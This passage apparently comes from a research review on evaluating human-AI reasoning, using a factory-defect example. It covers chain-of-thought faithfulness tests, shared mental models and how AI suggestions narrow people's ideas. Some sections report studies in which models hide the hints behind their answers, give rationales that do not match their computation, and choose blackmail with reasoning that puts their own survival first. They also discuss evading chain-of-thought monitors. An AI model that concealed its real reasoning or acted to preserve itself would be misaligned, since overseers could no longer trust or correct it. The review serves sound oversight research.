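| Change to the record | Sources | Assumptions | Inferences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| The AI drops the camera assumption | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| The AI also uses the part measurements | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| The analyst adopts the camera assumption | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
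| The AI drops the assumption and says that the cause is unproven | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The average is highest when the analyst makes the same mistake as the AI. It is lowest when the AI corrects its mistake and draws the right conclusion from its own evidence, because that conclusion conflicts with the analyst's. Opening one more file raises the average slightly more than dropping the assumption that undermines the whole argument.

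Reporting the three figures separately helps, but an assumption overlap of 0.50 still doesn't show which assumptions differ. A better report would list the unmatched assumptions and mark those that the conclusion depends on. The evaluator can find these by replacing each assumption with its opposite and checking whether the argument still works. The AI's argument from timing would survive if last year's defect reports were wrong, but not if the camera made a difference. The evaluator would therefore mark the camera assumption, along with the analyst's assumption that the measured parts are typical, since an unlucky sample could mislead her. The pair would then have two specific assumptions to discuss, which is more useful than a score of 0.63.

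The overlap also doesn't show which sources each of them missed. The AI used two of the analyst's four sources, and she used two of its three. The measurements that the AI lacks matter far more than the old reports that she lacks, but both lower the overlap equally. Reporting the two shares separately, 0.50 and 0.67, at least shows that the AI missed a larger share of her sources than she missed of its.

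An overlap figure also needs a human baseline, like the overlap between annotators that Machidon and colleagues reported. The factory could ask a second analyst to fill in the form. The AI's overlap of 0.40 would be unremarkable if the two analysts' sources overlapped by only 0.45, but it would need explaining if they overlapped by 0.90.

### Deciding whether two statements match

The counts depend on which entries the evaluator decides mean the same thing. Suppose the AI had written "nothing else changed that week" in place of its separate assumptions about the machines and the camera. A strict evaluator would find no match, while a lenient one would match this with the analyst's assumption that the machines ran as usual and leave the camera out of the comparison. Splitting the AI's sentence into one claim for each thing that might have changed avoids the problem, but only if the evaluator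 thinks of the camera.

Comparing words won't match reasoning that is the same but worded differently. A common alternative is to compare embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings tend to be close together. But embeddings also reflect subject matter, so "the new camera made no difference" and "the new camera made all the difference" may be close even though one is the AI's mistake and the other corrects it.

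*IDEAlign* (2025) tests computer measures of similarity against expert judgement. Experts see three pieces of free text and pick the one whose idea is least like the others. This is easier than rating similarity from 1 to 5, because the experts don't have to agree on what a 3 means. Researchers can check whether a measure picks the same odd one out, which it would do a third of the time by chance. On two sets of educational texts, one of interpretive analysis and one of feedback, embeddings and other vector-based measures largely failed to capture what experts considered similar. Giving an LLM the odd-one-out task improved agreement with the experts by 9% to 30%.

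The texts were educational annotations, so the factory's evaluator would need to run a small version of the test on reasoning elements. One set of three might be "the machines ran as usual", "no equipment was faulty" and "the new camera made no difference". If the factory's engineers pick the camera statement as the odd one out and the LLM picks another, the LLM shouldn't do the matching.

An odd-one-out test also has no threshold for when two statements match, so it always produces an odd one, even when all three statements mean the same thing or all three differ. To count shared assumptions, the evaluator still has to judge whether two statements match, ideally with a middle option between yes and no for cases where one is broader than the other. *IDEAlign* is therefore a way to choose a matching tool, and people should separately check some of that tool's yes-or-no decisions.

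Unstated content is probably harder to match. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) sorts pairs of extracted statements into exact matches, matches in meaning and non-matches. It also compares models' answers with the majority view of human participants. On one task, classifying the statements, the models agreed with the majority on only 56% to 75% of questions, and kappa indicated weak to minimal agreement. People flagged 3% to 14% of the models' statements as wrong, but they added a median of between 6 and 16 more. If this carries over to assumptions, most entries in a model's list will be reasonable, and the serious errors will be omissions. An evaluator who asks an LLM to list what the AI's argument takes for granted should therefore have a person add to the list before counting anything.

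### Measures of shared mental models

Researchers who study human teams have compared people's thinking for decades. They call the knowledge teammates have in common a shared mental model. The 2025 review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes a division between task models, which cover matters such as goals and required skills, and role models, which cover what each member can do. The element comparison above deals only with the task.

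In most of the methods, researchers ask each person the same structured questions separately. Participants might rate how strongly pairs of concepts are related, sort cards into groups or arrange concepts on a map (van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022, *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale*). Researchers can also build a map for each person from what they said or wrote, which limits the researchers' influence over the content but takes more work.

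Paired ratings could reveal a difference that neither the analyst nor the AI would mention unprompted. Each might rate how camera sensitivity relates to the reported defect rate, from −4 (more of one requires less of the other) to 4 (more of one requires more of the other). If the analyst answers 4 and the AI answers 0, the evaluator has found their disagreement about the camera.

The AI may well answer 4 too, since any capable model has learned that a more sensitive camera flags more parts. That rating would show that the AI has this knowledge, but its trace shows no sign that the AI applied it. The ratings also cover only the concepts researchers thought to include. Van Rensburg and colleagues note that these methods depend on a detailed task analysis, which takes time and makes results hard to compare across teams.

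Results can also depend on the formula used to measure similarity. Bedwell (2019), in *Adaptive Team Performance*, studied 60 student teams that ran a simulated hospital waiting room, some of which lost or exchanged a member partway through. She measured similarity using both the correlation and the distance between members' ratings. A correlation captures whether the ratings rise and fall together. If one person rates three pairs 4, 2 and 0 and another rates them 2, 0 and −2, the correlation is a perfect 1, although they disagree on every pair and, for the third, one sees no relation while the other sees a negative one. The distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) is about 3.5. In Bedwell's study, some relationships between membership changes, shared models and performance depended on which measure she used. The Alignment Score has a weakness similar to correlation's,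 because dividing by the total preserves the relative sizes of the entropies but removes their level.

Bedwell's teams also provide a rough human baseline. The average correlation between teammates' ratings was 0.38 for the task and 0.13 for how the team should work together, even though they had just planned the next stage. An analyst and an AI with similar correlations would be no worse matched than many human teams.

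Some measures cover the order of work and who is responsible for it. In *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members*, members of surgical teams put 20 tasks in order and assigned each to part of the team. Two people's similarity on a task is 1 − d/19, where d is the difference between the ranks they gave it and 19 is the largest possible difference. If an analyst ranked "test the new camera" third and an AI ranked it thirteenth, their similarity would be 1 − 10/19, or 0.47.

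For trauma teams, *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements* measures how often members agree on who is responsible for a task, as a share of all possible agreements, and how much their views of who should report to whom overlap. The same measures would be easy to apply to a human-AI pair. For example, the analyst might expect the AI to check the equipment records, while the AI expects her to handle equipment. Neither would then examine the camera, and comparing their arguments wouldn't show why.

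Van Rensburg and colleagues distinguish similarity from accuracy. Researchers measure accuracy by comparing a person's mental model with an expert's. Accuracy is a form of soundness, so measuring it requires an expert who knows what the camera does.

They also separate actual sharing from perceived sharing, which is how far teammates believe they understand things the same way. Their 20-item questionnaire measures perceived sharing and covers equipment, execution, interaction, team composition and timing. It takes a few minutes and suits any kind of team, but people can be wrong about how much they share. Earlier research they cite linked perceived sharing to a team's viability and actual sharing to its performance.

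A gap between an analyst's reasoning and an AI's could be a good warning sign of a hidden breakdown in the human-AI pair. An evaluator can look for this gap by having the analyst fill out the same questionnaire as the AI and comparing their answers.

It is less clear how to measure the AI's half. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes a study of human-agent teams in which the researchers couldn't evaluate the agents' mental models. A language model can at least answer the questions, but its answers may change with the wording or the order of the concepts. The evaluator should therefore ask each question several times in different forms, and count a difference between the AI and the analyst only if it is clearly larger than the differences among the AI's own answers.

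## Testing whether the written steps produced the answer

All of these comparisons assume that the AI's trace records its reasoning, but it may not. Suppose the plant manager ends a message to the factory's AI with "I suspect the new supplier", and the AI argues from the dates and recommends dropping the supplier. If the AI would have blamed whatever the manager suspected, its argument didn't affect the recommendation. An analyst who agreed with the argument would not be agreeing with the reasoning that produced the recommendation, and correcting the assumption about the camera wouldn't change what the AI recommended.

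*CASE* (2026), which proposes a method for making traces more faithful, describes the two possibilities as causal chains. In one, the question leads to the trace, which leads to the answer. In the other, a shortcut, the question leads directly to the answer. Both can operate at once, so a trace can be partly faithful, meaning it reflects some of what produced the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four requirements for a faithful trace: each step should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, the trace should include every important cause, and the reasoning should be sound. The last requirement doesn't quite fit, as they partly acknowledge, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. For example, the claim that the camera made no difference is unsound, but it may be what led to the recommendation.

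Sound reasoning can also be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe research by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found that the model used stored patterns, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside calculation. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard method of adding digit by digit and carrying, which would pass any check on soundness but doesn't match what they found.

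### Planting a hint

One way to test this is to add something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice prompts with examples in which the right option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their traces, the models never mentioned the order of the options and gave other reasons for their choices.

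Chen and colleagues (2025) put a suggested answer in the prompts of models trained to reason at length. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These rates depend heavily on the hint. Chua and Evans, using other prompts, found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, and *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that models mention a hint far more often when it is an equation than when it is a bare answer.

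Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They tested three small models and found that the hint test classed at least 80% of traces as unfaithful. When they replaced some of those traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so the text had affected those answers even though it left out the hint.

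They also sampled many traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. The nearly 90% result is weaker support than it seems, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would reach 89% over 16 attempts, and the factory's analyst reads only one. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or formatting.

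The objection is a good one, and Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for it in *Thought Branches*. They took 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of that trace into a prompt with no hint and had the model continue it 100 times. They repeated this with longer and longer parts of the trace.

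The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Hinted traces contained the word "Wait" 30% less often.

This is a problem for anyone comparing reasoning element by element. The manager's remark could lead the factory's AI to bring up the dates and leave out the camera. Each element in the trace would then be real and affect the answer, but the trace would not show why the AI chose them. The evaluator could find out by running the AI again without the remark.

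### Altering or removing steps

A hint test examines one influence on the answer, not the written steps. To test a step, researchers can delete or change it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues removed "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Models also correct errors without recording the correction. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a trace gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, a few lines later.

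Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a large version of this test. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step of the trace, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024:

| Problems | Accuracy before editing | Ignored the change | Corrected it | Carried the error through |
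|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model relied on the altered step much more often on problems that were hard for it. Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the variation they can explain to difficulty and less than 1% to the kind of edit, but their own figures suggest that the kind of edit matters more. On multistep arithmetic from the hard set, verbal edits such as a false analogy carried through to the answer in at most 24.2% of cases, while changed numbers did so in 64.5%.

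The last column is also an imperfect measure of whether the model uses its trace, because a model that notices a wrong step and corrects it has clearly used the text. The distinction between ignoring and correcting a step is unreliable too, since the results changed drastically when the researchers reworded the instructions to the LLM judge that sorted them.

Another weakness of edited steps is that the model would never have written them. Macar and colleagues tried to prevent models from choosing blackmail in a test scenario by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the blackmail rate, but sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. A test with handwritten edits can therefore make a trace look less important than it is.

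A deleted idea may also come back a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until it stayed out of the rest of the trace. In the blackmail scenario, some traces included sentences putting the model's survival first, which a labeller would probably record as the model's purpose. Those sentences were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision, so a comparison of stated purposes would have given the most weight to sentences that hardly mattered. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

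### Resampling from each step

Researchers can avoid handwritten edits by resampling the rest of the trace from a chosen point, as they do when estimating a step's value. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled 100 times for each sentence of 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model working on ten difficult mathematics problems. They compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning.

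Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt changed the final answers most. When the researchers instead cut the trace off and forced an immediate answer, calculations seemed most important. The two results are compatible because a model interrupted before a calculation can't use its result, but a model free to continue will usually do the calculation anyway once it has the plan.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's importance as its advantage. Let *s* be the question and the steps so far, and *a* the next step. V(*s*) is the probability that the model reaches a given final answer when it continues from *s*, and Q(*s*, *a*) is the same probability once *a* has been added. The advantage is the difference:

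A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

The given answer can be the correct one or the one the original trace reached. The trace's own answer suits a test of faithfulness, because it reflects what the model did, whether or not that answer was correct. The researchers estimated each probability from 50 continuations.

In one geometry problem, a model twice wondered whether it had made a mistake. The first time, it suspected the way it had set up the problem, and the probability of its final answer didn't change. The second time, it suspected the coordinates of one point and found a sign error there. The probability rose from about 52% to about 94%, so this step had an advantage of 0.42. With 50 continuations on each side, the standard error is

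√(0.52 × 0.48 / 50 + 0.94 × 0.06 / 50) ≈ 0.08

and a 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.57. The effect is clearly real, but its size is uncertain.

Smaller effects are much harder to detect. The researchers calculated that detecting a change of 0.1 by comparing two points could take about 392 continuations from each. They therefore pooled neighbouring points where the probability stayed level and looked for jumps between the level stretches. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 0.1 and could locate the jump at exactly that step.

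In the main test, which ran Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on mathematics problems with extended thinking switched off, only about 1.8% of steps met this standard. With thinking on, the share was about 0.5%. The remaining steps could still have influenced the answer collectively. Ten steps that each added 0.04 would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, yet none of them would count as consequential. The gradual influence that Macar and colleagues found could easily take this form.

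Resampling can also add to what we learn from a hint test. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and readers overwhelmingly thought they had. Without a hint, 58% of the model's responses contained a consequential step. When they added a sentence saying that an expert disagreed with the readers, the model sided with the expert 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained a consequential step. In most cases, the hint had apparently determined the answer before the reasoning began, including in traces that mentioned the expert.

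### Necessary steps with no advantage

But a step can be essential to an argument and still have an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model working out whether a logical expression is true. If the model always evaluates each part correctly, the probability of the right answer is already close to 100% before it writes any given part, so writing that part can't raise it. But if the model had written something different there, it might have got the answer wrong.

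Their reply is that a zero correctly shows that the step added nothing to what one could already predict. This is a fair description of what advantage measures, but an evaluator often wants to know what would have happened without the step. Du and colleagues derive a formula for that too. Let π be the probability that the model writes step *a* at this point, and let Q̄ be the average probability of the final answer after the other steps it might write. Then V = πQ + (1 − π)Q̄. Subtracting this from Q gives A = (1 − π)(Q − Q̄), and therefore

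Q − Q̄ = A / (1 − π)

Suppose the factory's AI assumes in 95% of its attempts that the camera made no difference. It recommends dropping the supplier 99% of the time when it writes this assumption and 49% of the time when it writes something else, a difference of 0.50. The assumption's advantage is only 0.05 × 0.50, or 0.025, far below the threshold of 0.1. The AI's worst mistake would be easy to miss using advantage because the AI makes it so consistently.

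To test whether a written assumption produced the answer, the evaluator needs to replace it and resample from that point, ideally using alternatives that the AI itself sometimes produces. If the AI never writes a different assumption, the evaluator has to write one by hand. Du and colleagues didn't test their second formula on data, because it requires deciding when two differently worded steps count as the same.

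The same issue affects one of their conclusions. With thinking switched on, the share of responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that thinking helps by effectively solving more problems before the response begins. But they measured that likelihood by letting the model continue reasoning, so a model that needed 300 more steps, and reliably completed them, would also appear to have solved the problem at the start.

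### Spotting the important steps by reading

Resampling every step takes a lot of compute, so it would help if a careful reader could tell which steps matter. Du and colleagues tested whether four LLM judges could do this. They gave each judge the question, the full response and one step, and asked it to estimate the step's advantage. They scored the judges by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a judge ranks the consequential steps above the rest. Random ranking would score about 0.02.

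Even predictions that matched the true advantages perfectly wouldn't score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of continuations. The researchers estimated a noise ceiling of about 0.6 by using half of the continuations to predict labels from the other half. The best untrained judge, a 27-billion-parameter model, scored about 0.065, roughly a ninth of that ceiling. Larger judges did better than smaller ones, and the study didn't include the strongest models of 2026, so a higher score may be possible from reading.

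Training helped the critics mostly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. Critics trained on measured probabilities scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those responses and 0.065 to 0.10 on correct ones. Among the 0.5% of steps that the critics ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in incorrect responses and 8% to 16% in correct ones. Part of the gap may arise because small models often produce a wrong answer abruptly at the end, so a critic can do well by flagging the final line. The factory's evaluator would not have this clue when the AI's recommendation turned out to be right.

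People seem to be poor at a related task. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people the reasoning traces of two models solving school arithmetic. Each of the 50 questions marked a target sentence and four earlier ones. Participants had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would make the model write something different in place of the target. They also saw what the model would have written instead.

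Participants answered correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Taking the most popular answer to each question raised accuracy to only 40%. Neither experience with AI nor a scientific education made a measurable difference. Participants scored 38% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 but 21% on those from Qwen3-32B, slightly worse than guessing.

The result casts less doubt on ordinary reading than it seems to. In Levy and colleagues' printed example, the target is "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct choice is a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, and one of the wrong choices is the sentence that first gives the 60 metres. Without the remark, the model would have started planning where it instead wrote the target sentence. Participants who chose the source of the number had understood the argument but failed to predict the next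 sentence. The problems were also so easy that the models solved all of them, and individual steps tend to matter least on easy problems.

An analyst can therefore still read a trace to check whether its argument is sound, but she shouldn't expect reading alone to show which sentence she would have to change to get a different recommendation.

### When the task needs the trace

Many of these results come from problems that the model could solve without much written reasoning. The strongest reply to them is that traces are more informative on problems where the model needs that reasoning. According to Du and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well. The paper's title gives a practical consequence: *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Barez and colleagues also cite *Monitoring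 Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that even traces that aren't fully faithful help people monitor models.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, makes a similar case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It treats the trace as a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, and asks whether the trace contains enough information for developers to monitor the model. Monitoring requires less than a full account of every influence, and METR's experiments suggest that the trace might contain enough.

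Tests on individual steps support the same conclusion. Jia and Mu found that errors carried through about ten times as often on hard reasoning as on school arithmetic. Du and colleagues found at least one consequential step in almost every response to the hardest competition problems, and in a smaller share of responses to easy ones. The effect depends on how hard the task is for the model being tested. Both studies used small models, so the same problems might be easy for a current one.

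However, writing out steps may help a model even if the content of those steps doesn't matter. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, helped models solve problems they had previously failed. In other experiments, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. An evaluator who shows that a model does worse without its trace would therefore still have to change the trace's content to test whether the answer depends on it.

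The factory's question is probably easy in this sense, since a capable model could blame the supplier immediately. The evaluator can check by asking for a recommendation without reasoning, perhaps 50 times. If nearly all the answers are the same as before, the AI didn't need the trace to reach its recommendation, and the evaluator should be especially cautious about treating the trace as the cause.

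Rewarding a model during training for how its trace reads can also make the trace less informative, because the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does.

### What an evaluator can claim without a test

The analyst's account of her own reasoning may also be unfaithful, since people rationalise, and nobody can run her 50 times from the same sentence to test it. Barez and colleagues still think it reasonable to hold AI to a higher standard, partly because others can cross-examine people and check their statements against documents. Unless the accounts are tested, a similarity score between the analyst and the AI only compares their stated reasoning.

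Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as a true account of its computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025. It classified 21.7% of them as relying on this assumption in their method or in a safety argument, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

An evaluator who has run no test can still describe and criticise the text. The table shows what further claims about the factory's AI would require:

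| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The written argument assumes that the camera made no difference | The trace |
| That assumption is false | The trace and a test of the old camera |
| The recommendation depends on that assumption | Resampling with the assumption replaced |
| The manager's remark influenced the recommendation | Repeated runs with and without the remark |
| Nothing outside the trace influenced the recommendation | More than any of these tests can provide |

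How much the missing evidence matters depends on the standard the evaluator chose. If the factory only needs a correct recommendation and can check the argument independently, it can use a sound argument regardless of how the AI produced it. But if the AI will act for the analyst without review, the evaluator has to predict what it will do when the next camera arrives, and an untested trace is a poor basis for that trust.

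## Success when an AI guides exploration

When the factory's defect rate rises to 5%, the analyst doesn't yet suspect the supplier or any other cause, so she asks the AI where to start. Wenskovitch and colleagues call this a cold start, in which the person's question is "what am I looking for?" In the Explorer-Guide pair, the AI suggests leads that might be useful, such as data sets, charts, questions or hypotheses. The person chooses among them until she has a question specific enough to investigate.

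Accuracy is a poor measure of this work because a suggestion like "check the machines" is neither true nor false, and it can be good advice even if the machines turn out to be fine. Acceptance rate, the share of suggestions the person follows, is easy to log, but a Guide can raise it by suggesting what the person already had in mind. An accepted suggestion can also do harm. If the AI first suggests looking at the supplier and the analyst spends a week checking deliveries, the suggestion counts as a success even though nobody has checked the camera.

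### What each party should achieve

Dasgupta and colleagues describe most of the aims in this table. The measures are one way to score them.

| Party | Aim | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | Read the person's purpose correctly | Share of claims in its restatement of the purpose that the person leaves unchanged |
| Guide | Cover the relevant possibilities | Share of an expert list that its suggestions include, and the spread among them |
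| Guide | Disclose how it ranks suggestions | Whether the order changes as the stated rule predicts |
| Explorer | End with a sharper question | Blind ratings of the question before and after |
| Explorer | Know what was left out | Her own list of unexamined possibilities, compared with the expert list |

Purpose is hard to infer at this stage. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that an Explorer may want novelty, insight and less risk at once, while the Guide pursues a narrower goal, such as predicted relevance. Suppose the factory's AI writes that the analyst wants to lower the reported defect rate, to do it this week and to keep the line running. She changes "reported defect rate" to "number of bad parts" and leaves the rest, so the AI got two of three claims right. But the claim she changed matters most, so the evaluator should keep the text of each correction as well as the count.

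People may also approve a restatement because it sounds reasonable. To find out how often this happens, the evaluator can give some participants a restatement with a deliberate error and count how many fix it.

The Guide should also explain why it ranked the supplier above the camera. Wenskovitch and colleagues want a rationale with every recommendation because people's trust in the information depends on it. But a model's stated rationale may not reflect how it produced the list. If the stated rationale is that causes are ranked by how easy they are to check, the evaluator can test it by adding that the old camera is still in the storeroom, which makes the camera easier to check, and seeing whether the camera moves up.

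Even simple labels on recommendations may help people explore data. *Deconstructing Categorization in Visualization Recommendation* (2021) tested Frontier, a tool that recommends charts under headings such as correlation and distribution. When participants explored data freely, they drew 171 insights from Frontier's recommendations and 96 from a baseline tool's. The headings show what kind of chart each recommendation is, but not why one ranks above another.

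In *Intent Graph*, Yang, Barrett and colleagues (2026) plan to study how an Explorer's question changes. Their tool breaks a vague question into a graph of more specific analyses, partly because people can't see what is missing from a short list of suggestions. Ten to twelve data analysts will state their question, and what they hope to find, before the tool shows them anything, so the researchers will have a record of intent that the tool can't have influenced. Participants may then refine the question, and the researchers will treat refinement as an outcome.

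The study has no results yet. As described, every participant uses the tool for both tasks, so it won't show whether people would have refined their questions just as much on their own. An evaluator would need some participants to do the same task without the Guide. Raters who don't know which question came first could then judge which is more specific, whether the data can answer each one, and what each one assumes. For example, "Which of the new supplier's deliveries are worst?" is more specific than "Why did defects go up?", but it assumes the supplier is to blame.

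### Covering the possibilities

To measure coverage, the evaluator needs a list of useful suggestions the Guide could have made. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) had an answer key for its task, which was to form hypotheses about possible terrorist activity from ten documents. A factory has no answer key, so its engineers would have to write the list. They will probably overlook something, and a Guide shouldn't be penalized for finding it. Before scoring, the engineers should review suggestions that aren't on the list, without knowing which Guide made them, and add the good ones.

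*Selenite* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed results on coverage. Its browser extension, of the same name, uses GPT-4 to list the criteria people commonly consider when choosing something, such as a baby stroller. For each of ten topics, two of the researchers compiled an answer list from the top five Google results. On average, Selenite listed 95% of the criteria on the answer list, and 80% of its suggestions were on it.

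Twelve people then read two web pages about strollers and two about robot vacuums, using Selenite for one topic and no aid for the other. They wrote down which criteria they thought were important and why. With Selenite, they finished 36% faster and recorded on average 12.9 valid criteria, compared with 6.8 without it. The researchers report that participants' lists covered 73.0% of the answer list with Selenite and 30.4% without it.

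Those coverage figures need some caution. The answer lists for the two topics had 22 and 23 criteria. The average counts would be only about 57% and 24% of lists that long, so the researchers may have scored against shorter ones. Participants could also see Selenite's list as they wrote, and it contained every criterion on both answer lists, so copying alone would have produced a high score. Participants had to give reasons, which makes pure copying less likely, but a test with the tool closed would better show what they had learned.

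When people leave a page, Selenite also shows which criteria they read about, which they skipped and which they have yet to see, and suggests two unseen ones to search for. Participants ran an average of 2.0 extra searches with Selenite and 0.3 without. In a follow-up with eight other people, four chose to revisit a topic they had already researched, and each found something new. One, a software engineer, found that he had never checked the licensing terms of a framework he had chosen years earlier.

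However, none of the eight asked Selenite for more criteria, although they knew they could. A long list may make people feel that nothing is missing, and Liu, Wu and colleagues warn that people can overlook whatever an initial list omits. The researchers also consider Selenite less suited to problems such as debugging, which have no established criteria, and the factory's problem is closer to debugging than to buying a stroller. An answer list taken from popular web pages would also reward a Guide for common knowledge, but the cause of a factory's problem may be particular to that factory.

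### Getting stuck on early ideas

Design fixation, an unconscious attachment to a limited set of ideas, affected people long before AI. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) cites research on design contests in which showing contestants the leading entries raised average quality but substantially lowered originality.

AI suggestions can have a similar effect. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues with the image generator Midjourney. People who used Midjourney produced less varied and less original designs than people who used Google Image Search or worked without aid, and they often imitated parts of the AI's pictures.

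Later studies suggest that the effect depends on when and how the AI contributes. In *Timing Matters* (2025), 60 participants came up with ideas on health topics and used an LLM either before or after thinking alone. Those who used it afterwards had more ideas, and their ideas were less similar to the LLM's. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people's ideas became more diverse after an AI asked them questions. An AI's suggestions made ideas less diverse when people were thinking of new uses for an object, but not when they were inventing products.

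Suggestions may even make people less attached to their first idea. In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025), one participant said the AI found surprising combinations within a range they had already explored, and that these sometimes gave the best results. This evidence is weaker than the experiments because it comes from participants' comments.

The factory's analyst should therefore list her own possible causes before she sees the AI's. This might protect her from fixation, and it gives the evaluator a baseline. If she lists the camera but drops it after talking to the AI, the Guide has done harm that counting its suggestions would not reveal.

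### When everyone gets the same ideas

A Guide can help each Explorer and still lead them all to similar results. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser found that people who used AI to write stories wrote more creative ones, but their stories were also more alike.

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, examined which kind of help causes this. They asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked alone, some first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, and some wrote their own metaphor and had GPT-4o suggest explanations of it. The researchers converted each metaphor into an embedding and measured its similarity to the average of the others in its group:

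| Writers | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Higher numbers mean the metaphors were more alike. AI metaphors made both groups' work more similar, while AI explanations made little difference to the metaphors themselves. But when the researchers measured each metaphor together with its explanation, the work of writers who had help with explanations had also become more similar.

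On average, raters who didn't know about the AI help judged the metaphors from the group that saw AI ideas to be more fitting and better explained. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept suggestions that made the group's work less varied. This is another problem with measuring success by acceptance.

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, show why an evaluator should measure spread across users as well as within one list. They collected ideas for products that college students might buy and defined diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of ideas. Ideas from people scored 0.773, a sample from GPT-4o's long lists scored 0.679, and ideas that GPT-4o produced each in a fresh session scored 0.452. A long list can look reasonably varied even though a hundred people who each ask for one idea would get much the same idea.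 Similarly, if ten factories ask the same AI why their defects rose, they could all miss the same cause.

Combining ideas from four companies' models raised diversity to 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the human score. Giving GPT-4o random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised it to 0.757. But Dong and Yakura had less success with personas based on the real writers in their study. Their most varied simulated group, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, was only about 75% as diverse as people writing without AI. An evaluator should test whether personas make a Guide's suggestions more diverse on the specific task before relying on them.

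Another approach is to show people which answers are common. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) presents a tool that samples a model 12 times for each request, plots the answers on a map and shades the area where they cluster. A slider pushes new text away from that area. In a study with 16 people, 11 were willing to use the strongest setting for several tasks, compared with 3 for ordinary output. The map would help the factory's analyst, but the slider might not, because common explanations for a rise in defects are often the most likely.

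A Guide could increase the spread of its suggestions by adding irrelevant ones, such as investigating the car park, so spread doesn't measure coverage either. Terwiesch and colleagues measured coverage separately, as the distance from each human idea to the nearest AI idea. As the number of GPT-4o ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the human idea that was hardest to match, it fell less, from 0.762 to 0.711. Generating more suggestions helps, but an analyst trying to fix a production line won't read a thousand of them.

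### Comparing two Guides

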